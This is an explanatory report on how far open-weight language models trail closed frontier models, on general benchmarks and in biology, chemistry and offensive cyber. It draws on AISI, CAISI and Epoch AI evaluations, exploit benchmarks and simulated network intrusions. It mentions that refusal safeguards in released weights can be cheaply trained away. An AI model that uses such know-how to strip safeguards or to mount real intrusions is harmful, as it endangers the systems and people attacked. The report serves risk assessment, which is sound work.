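# How far open-weight AI models trail closed frontier models in biology, chemistry and cyber

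## What is being compared, and in which domains?

Companies release large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in one of two ways. Some publish the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds, so that anyone can download and run it. These are called open-weight models. Other companies keep the weights private and sell access to these closed models through a website or a programming interface. The two groups now perform similarly on general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best downloadable model about three months behind the best public closed one in early December 2026. The gap may not be as small in fields where the same skill could help someone cause mass harm. Governments and developers worry most about offensive cyber operations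 (breaking into computer systems), biology and chemistry.

### Open-weight and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A closed model is reachable only through interfaces that its developer controls. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, draws the line in the same place in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

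"Open-source" is a stricter term than "open-weight", though writers often use it loosely for the same models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases called open-source leave out the training data and the full code, so outsiders can alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. The missing data hardly matters for misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run the model or train it further.

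Meta's Llama models were the best-known open-weight family in 2024. The lead has since passed to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Zhipu AI (GLM). In October 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) estimated that more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would outrank the best Western one without two new American models. These are Beam, from the startup Reflection, and an 816-billion-parameter model that Meta presented in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

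| Released | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta (US) |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba (China) |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI (US) |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI (China) |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) |
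| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI (China) |
| 27 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) |
| 18 August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI (China) |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Alibaba (China) |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Meta (US) |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | DeepSeek (China) |
| 4 November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) |
| 1 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | Amazon (US) |

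A model's launch and the release of its weights can fall on different days. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable level territory* (2026), but the weights went online only on 27 July (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Until then K3 was effectively a closed model, and AISI waited for the weights before testing it. Eleven days is a short delay, but not a negligible one when the whole lag is a few months.

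### Three frontiers

"Frontier" means the strongest models at a given date. Which models count as candidates is less obvious, and the choice changes every measured lag.

The usual comparison is with the public frontier, the closed models that any customer can use. On 3 December 2026 the leader on the index Raschka used was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. There may also be a more capable restricted frontier, made up of closed models or capabilities available only to selected users. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and in April 2026 AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber ability in that model and one other closed model. One model can belong to both frontiers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it promised ordinary subscribers access within days but kept the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers, as Axios reported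 in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

The internal frontier consists of models that nobody outside the company can use. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out the highest danger level in its own rules for Astra, which it had not yet released. The public release came 27 days later. A lag measured from the release date omits those 27 days and any time the ability existed before anyone tested for it. Raschka acknowledges that his own figures have this limitation, since laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

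The right frontier to compare against depends on the use. An attacker choosing a tool today can pick from public closed models and open-weight ones, so the relevant gap is between those two. For defenders, AISI describes the lag as preparation time. Those with access to the strongest closed systems can use it to fix weaknesses before similar abilities spread without the same protections. This time starts when defenders get access to the restricted model.

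### Why these domains, and what a threshold is

A hazard domain is a field in which capability can help cause mass harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, sets out criteria for choosing among these fields. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely when it can measure the capability and trace a plausible path from the model to severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also have been impossible at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or beyond remedy.

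Cyber meets those tests, and so does a combined category of biology and chemistry. OpenAI's third tracked category, AI self-improvement, mainly concerns what happens inside AI companies. OpenAI lists nuclear and radiological threats for further research. Its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to match new Californian and European rules, covers cyber offence along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

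Biology, chemistry and cyber are dual-use fields, meaning that helpful and harmful work require largely the same skills. A model that can guide a laboratory experiment is useful to a drug researcher, but OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that it might also help someone with minimal expertise recreate a known biological threat. The need for laboratories and materials is still a barrier, though not an absolute one. Cyber work happens entirely on computers, which makes the danger more direct and realistic tests much easier to build. Chemistry is the least measured of the three. OpenAI builds safeguards against chemical threats, but it prioritizes biological tests and treats their results as indicators for both, on the grounds that biological threats could be more severe.

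A capability threshold describes, in advance, something a model could do or help a person do that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. The developer commits to extra protections if a model crosses it. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, enabling them to create known biological or chemical threats. In cyber, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High in either area. The level above, "Critical", covers unprecedented dangers, such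 as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and requires safeguards during development.

A model can count as High even if a dozen other models already offer the same help, because the baseline is fixed at 2021, before any of those models existed.

Thresholds are also a poor measure of the gap, because two models rated High can still differ widely in capability, and two nearly equal models can fall on opposite sides of the line. No single score determines a rating. OpenAI uses test results as indicators, a group of its leaders makes a recommendation, and the company can decide the outcome out of caution. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that by December 2025 the company was planning as though each new model could reach High in cyber. OpenAI also assessed gpt-oss, its own open-weight release, against the High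 threshold before publishing the weights. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in cyber. The threshold definitions date from April 2025 and may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way.

### Four kinds of evidence

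No one can directly test whether a model would help a stranger cause a catastrophe, so evaluators use substitute tests. These vary considerably in how closely they resemble real misuse.

Knowledge questions are the least direct test of whether a model can help with practical work. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry, on subjects such as experiment design and laboratory technique. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models passed the biology experts in early 2024, and the best later scored about 60% higher than the experts, at roughly 61%. Such tests are cheap to run and identical for every model, which makes them the easiest way to compare open-weight and closed models. But scores bunch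 together once most models do well, and public question sets may be contaminated, meaning that the questions or close copies of them were in the training data.

Troubleshooting questions are closer to lab work. The evaluator describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks for the likely cause, which people usually learn to identify through their own failures. AISI's experts scored 44% on these questions in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat them in mid-2024, and by the time of the report every frontier model AISI tested could. AISI also used photographs, for example of a contaminated dish, because a beginner may not know how to describe the problem. Models overtook the experts on these in mid-2025. This is better evidence of practical help, but someone has already noticed the problem and supplied the relevant details. Other language models also grade the answers, a method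 AISI itself thinks needs improvement.

In agent tasks, the model uses tools, such as a command line or web search, to work through many steps without help. A common form in cyber is the capture-the-flag task, in which the model exploits a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden string. A cyber range is a larger test, in which the model attempts a multi-step attack on a simulated network. In a biology agent task, AISI asked models to design plasmids, small circles of DNA common in genetic engineering. It found that the models could fetch the right sequences from databases but struggled to complete the design.

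Success on an agent task is strong evidence that a model has the skills the task requires, because the model actually completed it. However, AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good result there does not establish that the model could break into a well-guarded company. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that stalls halfway through a range may lack a cyber skill or may just be unable to follow a long plan.

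The result also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, further training or more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Much of that effort goes into the harness, the software that gives a model tools and memory and runs it in a loop; AISI calls it a scaffold. In one experiment, AISI spent two weeks improving the harness without changing the model, and raised the model's score on a set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the best harness, the model also reached a 25% success rate using about 13% of the tokens it needed with an unimproved one.

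When open-weight and closed models are compared, a difference in harness can look like a difference in ability. AISI made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models in its cyber comparison and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly. People who download a model can keep improving both the harness and the model long after evaluators publish their results.

Uplift studies directly measure how much better people do with a model than without it. One group works on a task with AI, another with only the internet or other ordinary sources, and the difference in their results is the uplift. In a study that AISI describes, non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for a virology procedure. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with the internet group. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities,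 a 20% success rate in the internet group would correspond to a little over 50% in the AI group. A feasible protocol is still some way from a finished experiment, but AISI reports that novices with a model's help have also succeeded at hard tasks in a real laboratory, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This last finding doesn't establish that heavier use caused the success, because keener or abler participants may also ask more questions.

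Even a good uplift study has to use a harmless task in place of the dangerous one and volunteers in place of attackers. The larger difficulty is that such trials need many participants and a lot of time, so evaluators cannot easily repeat them for every new release, let alone for an open-weight and a closed model under the same conditions. Estimates of a lag therefore have to rely on question sets and agent tasks.

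### Capability and safeguards

All four methods are meant to measure capability, which is what a model can do. What a model will do when asked also depends on its safeguards, the measures a developer takes against misuse. Model-level safeguards include training the model to refuse certain requests. System-level safeguards include classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers), monitoring, and bans on abusive users.

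Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing requests, and can run it without the developer's classifiers and monitoring. The developer cannot recall the weights after release because it cannot fix or delete the copies on other people's machines.

Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military projects used Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. A more promising idea is to leave hazardous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous ability to unlock. AISI saw early evidence that this can work but found it unclear how precisely it can target the dangerous knowledge. Because this method reduces the model's capability itself, it would also lower the model's score.

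The developer of a closed model keeps control over how it responds to users. For instance, according to the safety overview, GPT-6 Astra was trained so that OpenAI can make it refuse more readily for users OpenAI has flagged as high-risk. A tester who scores such refusals as wrong answers will underestimate the model's capabilities.

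## How far behind are open-weight models on general benchmarks?

General benchmarks largely avoid the problem of refusals, because models refuse few questions about mathematics, science or ordinary programming. Developers also run these benchmarks on nearly every release, so there is much more data than in any hazard domain. Even so, estimates of the lag made in 2026 range from about two to about eight months, mostly because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

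### Score gap and lag

The score gap is the difference between two models' scores on the same test at the same date. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. On a chart of scores over time, the score gap is the vertical distance between the closed and open-weight frontiers, and the lag is the horizontal distance.

The gap in points can change while the lag in months stays the same. Suppose the best closed model's score starts at 100 points and rises by one point a month for a year, then by two points a month. If the best open-weight model always has the score that the best closed model had four months earlier, the gap between them grows from four points to eight.

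| Month | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Score gap | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 108 | 4 | 4 months |
| 14 | 116 | 110 | 6 | 4 months |
| 16 | 120 | 112 | 8 | 4 months |
| 20 | 128 | 120 | 8 | 4 months |

If the closed frontier starts improving twice as fast, a steady four-month lag produces twice the gap in scores, even if open-weight developers have not slowed down. The frontier has sped up in roughly this way. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the top score on its general index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before answering). The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. A four-month lag equals a gap of two points at the slower rate and nearly five at the faster one.

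Scores of real models also rise in jumps, so a short lag can coincide with a large score gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a June 2026 comparison by the GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026), used the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, but it trailed Claude Fable 5, which had already scored 60, by nine points. The lag better indicates how long defenders have to prepare, while the score gap better indicates how much capability an attacker loses today by using downloadable weights.

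### What a score gap means for a single task

Index points have no obvious meaning on their own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes them easier to interpret by borrowing from item response theory, a method for comparing students who have answered exam questions of varying difficulty. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated 35 models as the students and the tasks in 16 benchmarks as the questions. Each model has an ability and each task has a difficulty. The chance that the model solves the task is the logistic function of ability minus difficulty:

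chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. That chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and zero as it falls below. CAISI estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, choosing the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A given advantage in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, however hard. On CAISI's published scale, a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds by ten (CAISI, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026), so a 200-point advantage multiplies them by about three.

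DeepSeek V4 Pro received 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 received 999 and GPT-5.5 received 1,260. The 460 points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 multiply the odds by 10 to the power of 460/400, which is about 14. Take a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. Its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 to 1, and 14 successes in 15 attempts is about 93%. The same calculation works for harder and easier tasks:

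| DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | Claude Opus 4.6 (999) | GPT-5.5 (1,260) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

The three models perform almost equally on the easy task in the bottom row, but on the hard task GPT-5.5 usually succeeds and V4 Pro nearly always fails. An old benchmark of mostly easy tasks will therefore show a small score gap even when the difference in ability is large.

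The factor of 14 is approximate, because CAISI gives a margin of 28 points either way for both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. If those errors are independent, the true gap is probably between about 420 and 500 points, or a factor of 11 to 18. A more serious limitation is that the statistical model assigns each system a single ability score for all tasks. CAISI's figures combine five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) with equal weight, and V4 Pro came much closer to GPT-5.5 in some of them than in others. The 93% is a prediction for a typical task in that mixture, and it could be far off for a biology task or a cyber attack.

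### The Epoch Capabilities Index

CAISI ran its own tests, while Epoch AI built its index largely to make use of existing results. Those results are hard to combine because developers report different benchmarks and most benchmarks become too easy within a few years. The index can still put two models with no benchmark in common on one scale, as long as each shares a benchmark with a third model.

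Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted the original version to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The formula resembles CAISI's, but it predicts a model's score on a whole benchmark and adds a slope for each one:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A benchmark's slope sets how sharply it separates models near its difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, so a model with that capability should score 50% on either. A model eight points stronger should score about 84% on ARC-AGI but only about 65% on WeirdML. The same gap in general capability can therefore look large or small depending on which benchmark a developer reports.

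The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores other models relative to them. Epoch AI noted that when the index launched, five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of a model's time horizon, the length of task (measured in skilled human working time) that it completes half the time. By that rule of thumb, eight points would be about a threefold difference in task length.

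In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months), with an average score gap of 7 points. The lag varied a great deal. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model from the summer of 2024 until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

The next estimate, from May 2026, was a gap of four months and 8 points. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it refitted the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. The closed model counted as not significantly better if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits.

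This rule is generous, since a model can lose 94 comparisons out of 100 and still count as level. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 153.5. The uncertainty around each score spans more than ten points, so the two can count as level under the generous rule but not under the stricter one. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored 159.4, almost eight points higher.

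The stricter figure also fits the 8-point score gap better, since the closed frontier, at 14 points a year, takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points. Readers who take "four months" to mean that an open-weight model is as strong as the closed leader of four months ago are probably overestimating it.

It is harder to say whether the lag grew between the two estimates. The later estimate of four months lies well inside the earlier one's confidence interval and covers only five months of releases. The score gap had also shrunk again by 1 September 2026, when Mozilla, which promotes open-source AI, reported a five-point difference on the same index. Mozilla also fitted time-horizon data and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months.

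### Counting back from a release date

Raschka's December 2026 estimate of about three months uses a simpler method and a different scale, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. He counts back from the day an open model's weights become public to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. He does not account for statistical noise.

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
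|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on 3 December, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its lag had grown from 64 days to 93 because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight release. A lag grows by one day each day until the next strong release, so lags measured on launch day are shorter than the average over a whole period. Epoch AI's day-by-day method includes this waiting time, but most announcements of new models do not.

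People also read trends into model launches. Lambert's newsletter Interconnects estimated in July 2026 that Kimi K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five, which agrees with Raschka's 95 days. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a company blog post from June, extended a line of best fit on one index until the lag reached zero, on 3 December 2026. Raschka counted a lag of 93 days on that date. The post also cautioned that a single benchmark might not give the whole picture, and repeated the exercise on 18 benchmarks.

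The same lag can also have different consequences. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were both roughly three to four months behind at release. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. The tasks a downloaded model can do depend on its absolute capability, which has risen sharply even though the lag has not changed much.

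### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro

On the benchmarks reported in DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then around two months old. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

A badly configured model could have produced the lower result, so CAISI checked its setup by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The main remaining explanation is the choice of benchmarks. DeepSeek could choose which results to feature, while CAISI committed to its nine benchmarks in advance. Two of the nine used tasks that developers could not simply download and train on: a restricted set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a command-line program in a different programming language. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6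 by 5 percentage points on a well-known public test of software engineering and by 16 on PortBench.

Something similar happened two months later with GLM-5.2. Its developer placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private test.

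Open-weight developers may tune their models more closely to public benchmarks, which would explain these results. Epoch AI cites some evidence that they do, and warns that its own index may understate the gap for this reason. Contamination would have a similar effect. The PortBench comparison can't separate these explanations from a third, that V4 Pro is weaker at rewriting whole programs, which is a different skill from fixing a reported fault. Which explanation is right hardly matters for estimating the lag, because a model that does well only on familiar kinds of test is less capable elsewhere than those tests suggest.

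New tests give some further support. Epoch AI's summary page, *Open-weight models*, includes a September 2026 benchmark on reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, which few developers are likely to have trained for. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on that benchmark and by six to seven months on Epoch AI's separate cyber index. The furniture test has only 60 photographs, so it is weak evidence by itself.

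CAISI's eight-month estimate also depends on how it chose and weighted its benchmarks. Each of the five domains counts for a fifth of the total, and some domains rest on a single benchmark. More weight on mathematics, where V4 Pro nearly matched the closed models, would have shortened the estimated lag. Still, eight months is the more credible of the two figures for V4 Pro, because a set of benchmarks fixed beforehand is better evidence than one chosen by the company selling the model.

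That lag doesn't apply to every open-weight model in 2026. CAISI found GLM-5.2, released in June, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which puts it about six months behind. This is nearly twice the 3.4 months yaroslavvb counted for the same model on a different index.

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's chart for V4 Pro as showing a gap that widens over time, while CAISI describes a lead of roughly eight months. CAISI draws straight trend lines, and two straight lines that move apart vertically also move apart horizontally, so a widening score gap on its chart would mean a growing lag. Both readings could be right if the frontier were accelerating, as in the invented example above, but straight lines don't show acceleration. GLM-5.2's shorter lag two months later is evidence against a growing lag, though one model is not enough to settle it.

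### Which closed models count

CAISI's charts compare American models with Chinese ones, which only indirectly compares closed models with open-weight ones. The two comparisons give similar results in 2026, because most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but they differ over a longer period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023. The average was seven months, about twice the average lag it found for open-weight models from January 2023 to October 2025. Much of the difference is due to Meta's Llama models, which kept the open-weight frontier close to the closed one in 2024 but are American, so they do not reduce the Chinese lag.

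The lag also depends on whether restricted and internal models count as part of the frontier. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, gives it to selected customers in March and sells it to everyone from June. If an open-weight model matches it in September, the lag is three months behind the public frontier, six behind the restricted one and eight behind the internal one.

Adding a restricted model to a comparison does not always change the lag straight away. CAISI's assessment of V4 Pro compared publicly released models, but its assessment of GLM-5.2 also included Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had the highest score of any closed model on five of the nine benchmarks, which widened the score gap on those tests. It did not change GLM-5.2's overall lag, because the model that GLM-5.2 matched, GPT-5.2, had been public since December. Mythos Preview will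 affect the lag only when open-weight models reach its level. The lag will then run from the date when selected organisations first had access to it, instead of the later date when the public could buy an equally good model.

Internal models are harder to include, because outsiders rarely know when a company first had a given capability. Epoch AI and Raschka both leave them out. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its estimate may be too low, since leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons. Adding the 27 days between OpenAI's disclosure about GPT-6 Astra and its public release, for example, would make a 93-day lag almost a third longer.

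## How far behind are they in offensive cyber tasks?

Cyber has more direct comparisons between open-weight and closed models than biology or chemistry, because evaluators can run every new model against the same simulated target. In comparisons published between July and October 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly four to seven months behind, which is within the range for general benchmarks. However, closed models made some of their largest cyber advances only in April 2026 or later, and open-weight models score much lower on tests of those newer abilities. Open-weight models are also further behind on long attacks than on short exercises.

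### Short tasks

AISI's July study began with 70 short tasks, sorted by how much experience a person would typically need to complete them. The tasks cover skills such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, working out what a program does without its source code, attacking a website and breaking weak cryptography.

| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security knowledge | 18 |
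| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and AISI compared the average success rates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

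GLM-5.2 kept pace at all four levels, though the expert result is the least certain. That level has only eight tasks, so a single task can move the score by up to 12.5 percentage points. AISI also checked whether the token limit had distorted the comparison, since a model that uses tokens inefficiently can score poorly on a small budget. When it ran all 96 of its tasks with 50 million tokens for each, both open-weight models still matched the same closed models.

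In AISI's internal tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed closed frontier models by six to ten months. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, gives that older figure some support. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 40% on Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag tasks, and 50.5% on CVE-Bench, which uses known vulnerabilities in real web software. Claude Opus 4, by then more than five months old, scored 46.9% and 66.7%, so Kimi K2 Thinking lagged by more than five months on both tests. The results for OpenAI's gpt-oss were less clear, since it beat Opus 4 on Cybench with 49.5% but scored only 42.2% on CVE-Bench.

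The lag therefore seems to have shortened, but only relative to the closed models of February 2026. Neither GLM-5.2 nor V4 Pro had reached the level of Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, the two models that produced the April jump. AISI warns that its result does not predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce that jump. If they take longer to do so than they took to match earlier advances, the lag will grow again.

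Open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4 Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so actual costs could differ.

At those prices, one Opus 4.5 attempt costs as much as about 45 V4 Pro attempts. Suppose V4 Pro has a 5% chance of solving some harder task on each attempt, at the same cost per attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It would then have about a 90% chance (1 − 0.95^45) of succeeding at least once in 45 attempts. Cheap retries can make up for a lot of unreliability when failed attempts have no consequences, but they don't help with a task the model can't do at all.

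### Exploit development

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its owner did not intend. In the same month, CAISI tested GLM-5.2's ability to write exploits with ExploitBench, a public benchmark developed at Carnegie Mellon University. The benchmark contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can.

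ExploitBench gives partial credit through 16 flags, which range from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program to arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code they like. A model's score is the percentage of available flags it captures across all 41 vulnerabilities.

CAISI's second test, CTF-Archive, consists of 285 difficult capture-the-flag tasks from a platform at Arizona State University. It has no partial credit.

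| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards for these tests, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them. GLM-5.2 trailed all three closed models on both benchmarks. It was only nine points behind Opus 4.8 on CTF-Archive, but on ExploitBench Mythos Preview captured more than two and a half times as many flags as GLM-5.2.

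CAISI nevertheless judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. It used the statistical model described in the previous section, fitted to cyber results alone. AISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 using its own tasks, which makes this one of the better-supported estimates of the lag. The lag is shorter than the six months CAISI found for GLM-5.2 across all domains, so cyber was a relative strength for this model. GLM-5.2 can be only four months behind and still score far below Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 because both came out after Opus 4.6 and performed much better.

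Kimi K3 appeared a few weeks later. UK AISI put off its full comparison until the weights were out, but it published preliminary results with CAISI on 23 July. K3's hosting setup limited the two institutes to a small selection of tests. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench.

CAISI's own report had given GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark, and neither document explains the difference. Chance might explain it. CAISI's score has a margin of 0.9 points, apparently one standard error. If the later score is equally uncertain, the 2.6-point difference is about twice its own standard error, near the edge of what random variation would usually produce. Different settings or averaging methods could also explain it. The discrepancy is too small to affect the ranking, in which K3 was clearly ahead of GLM-5.2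 and clearly behind the leading closed models.

The gap is wider at the top of the scale than the overall percentages suggest. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most cyber-capable models did so on 20 on average. All of K3's 32% came from lesser steps. Zero successes in 41 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 7%, so K3 might succeed occasionally, but far less than half the time. This difference matters more than the overall score to an attacker who needs full control of the target.

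One weakness of ExploitBench is that models can capture a flag through a bug other than the intended one. The benchmark's paper examined how often captured flags came from the intended vulnerability, and noze's *GLM-5.3*, an article on an Italian website, gives the range as 36.4% to 83.1% depending on the model. This makes the benchmark a noisier measure of skill with a given flaw, but the results are still concerning because an attacker can use any bug that works.

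The benchmark has also become too easy for the best closed models, so it can no longer show how far ahead they are. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it in OpenAI's tests, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, and 39% on a version that OpenAI rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder, or Astra may have seen material about the older ones during training.

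### The Last Ones

Intruders usually have to break into one machine, learn what else is on the network and move from one system to the next. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" tests whether models can do this on a simulated company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack starts after the intruder has gained initial access and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

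In AISI's July study, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled. V4 Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not one of the strongest cyber models even at release. V4 Pro therefore lags by more than seven months on this range, so AISI's headline figure of four to seven months slightly understates its lag.

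AISI saw broadly similar results on its other ranges, but it treats them as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has far fewer ranges.

Kimi K3 went further, reaching step 17 on average in the joint assessment, compared with step 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. It completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs. Four publicly released closed models had already completed the range, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten.

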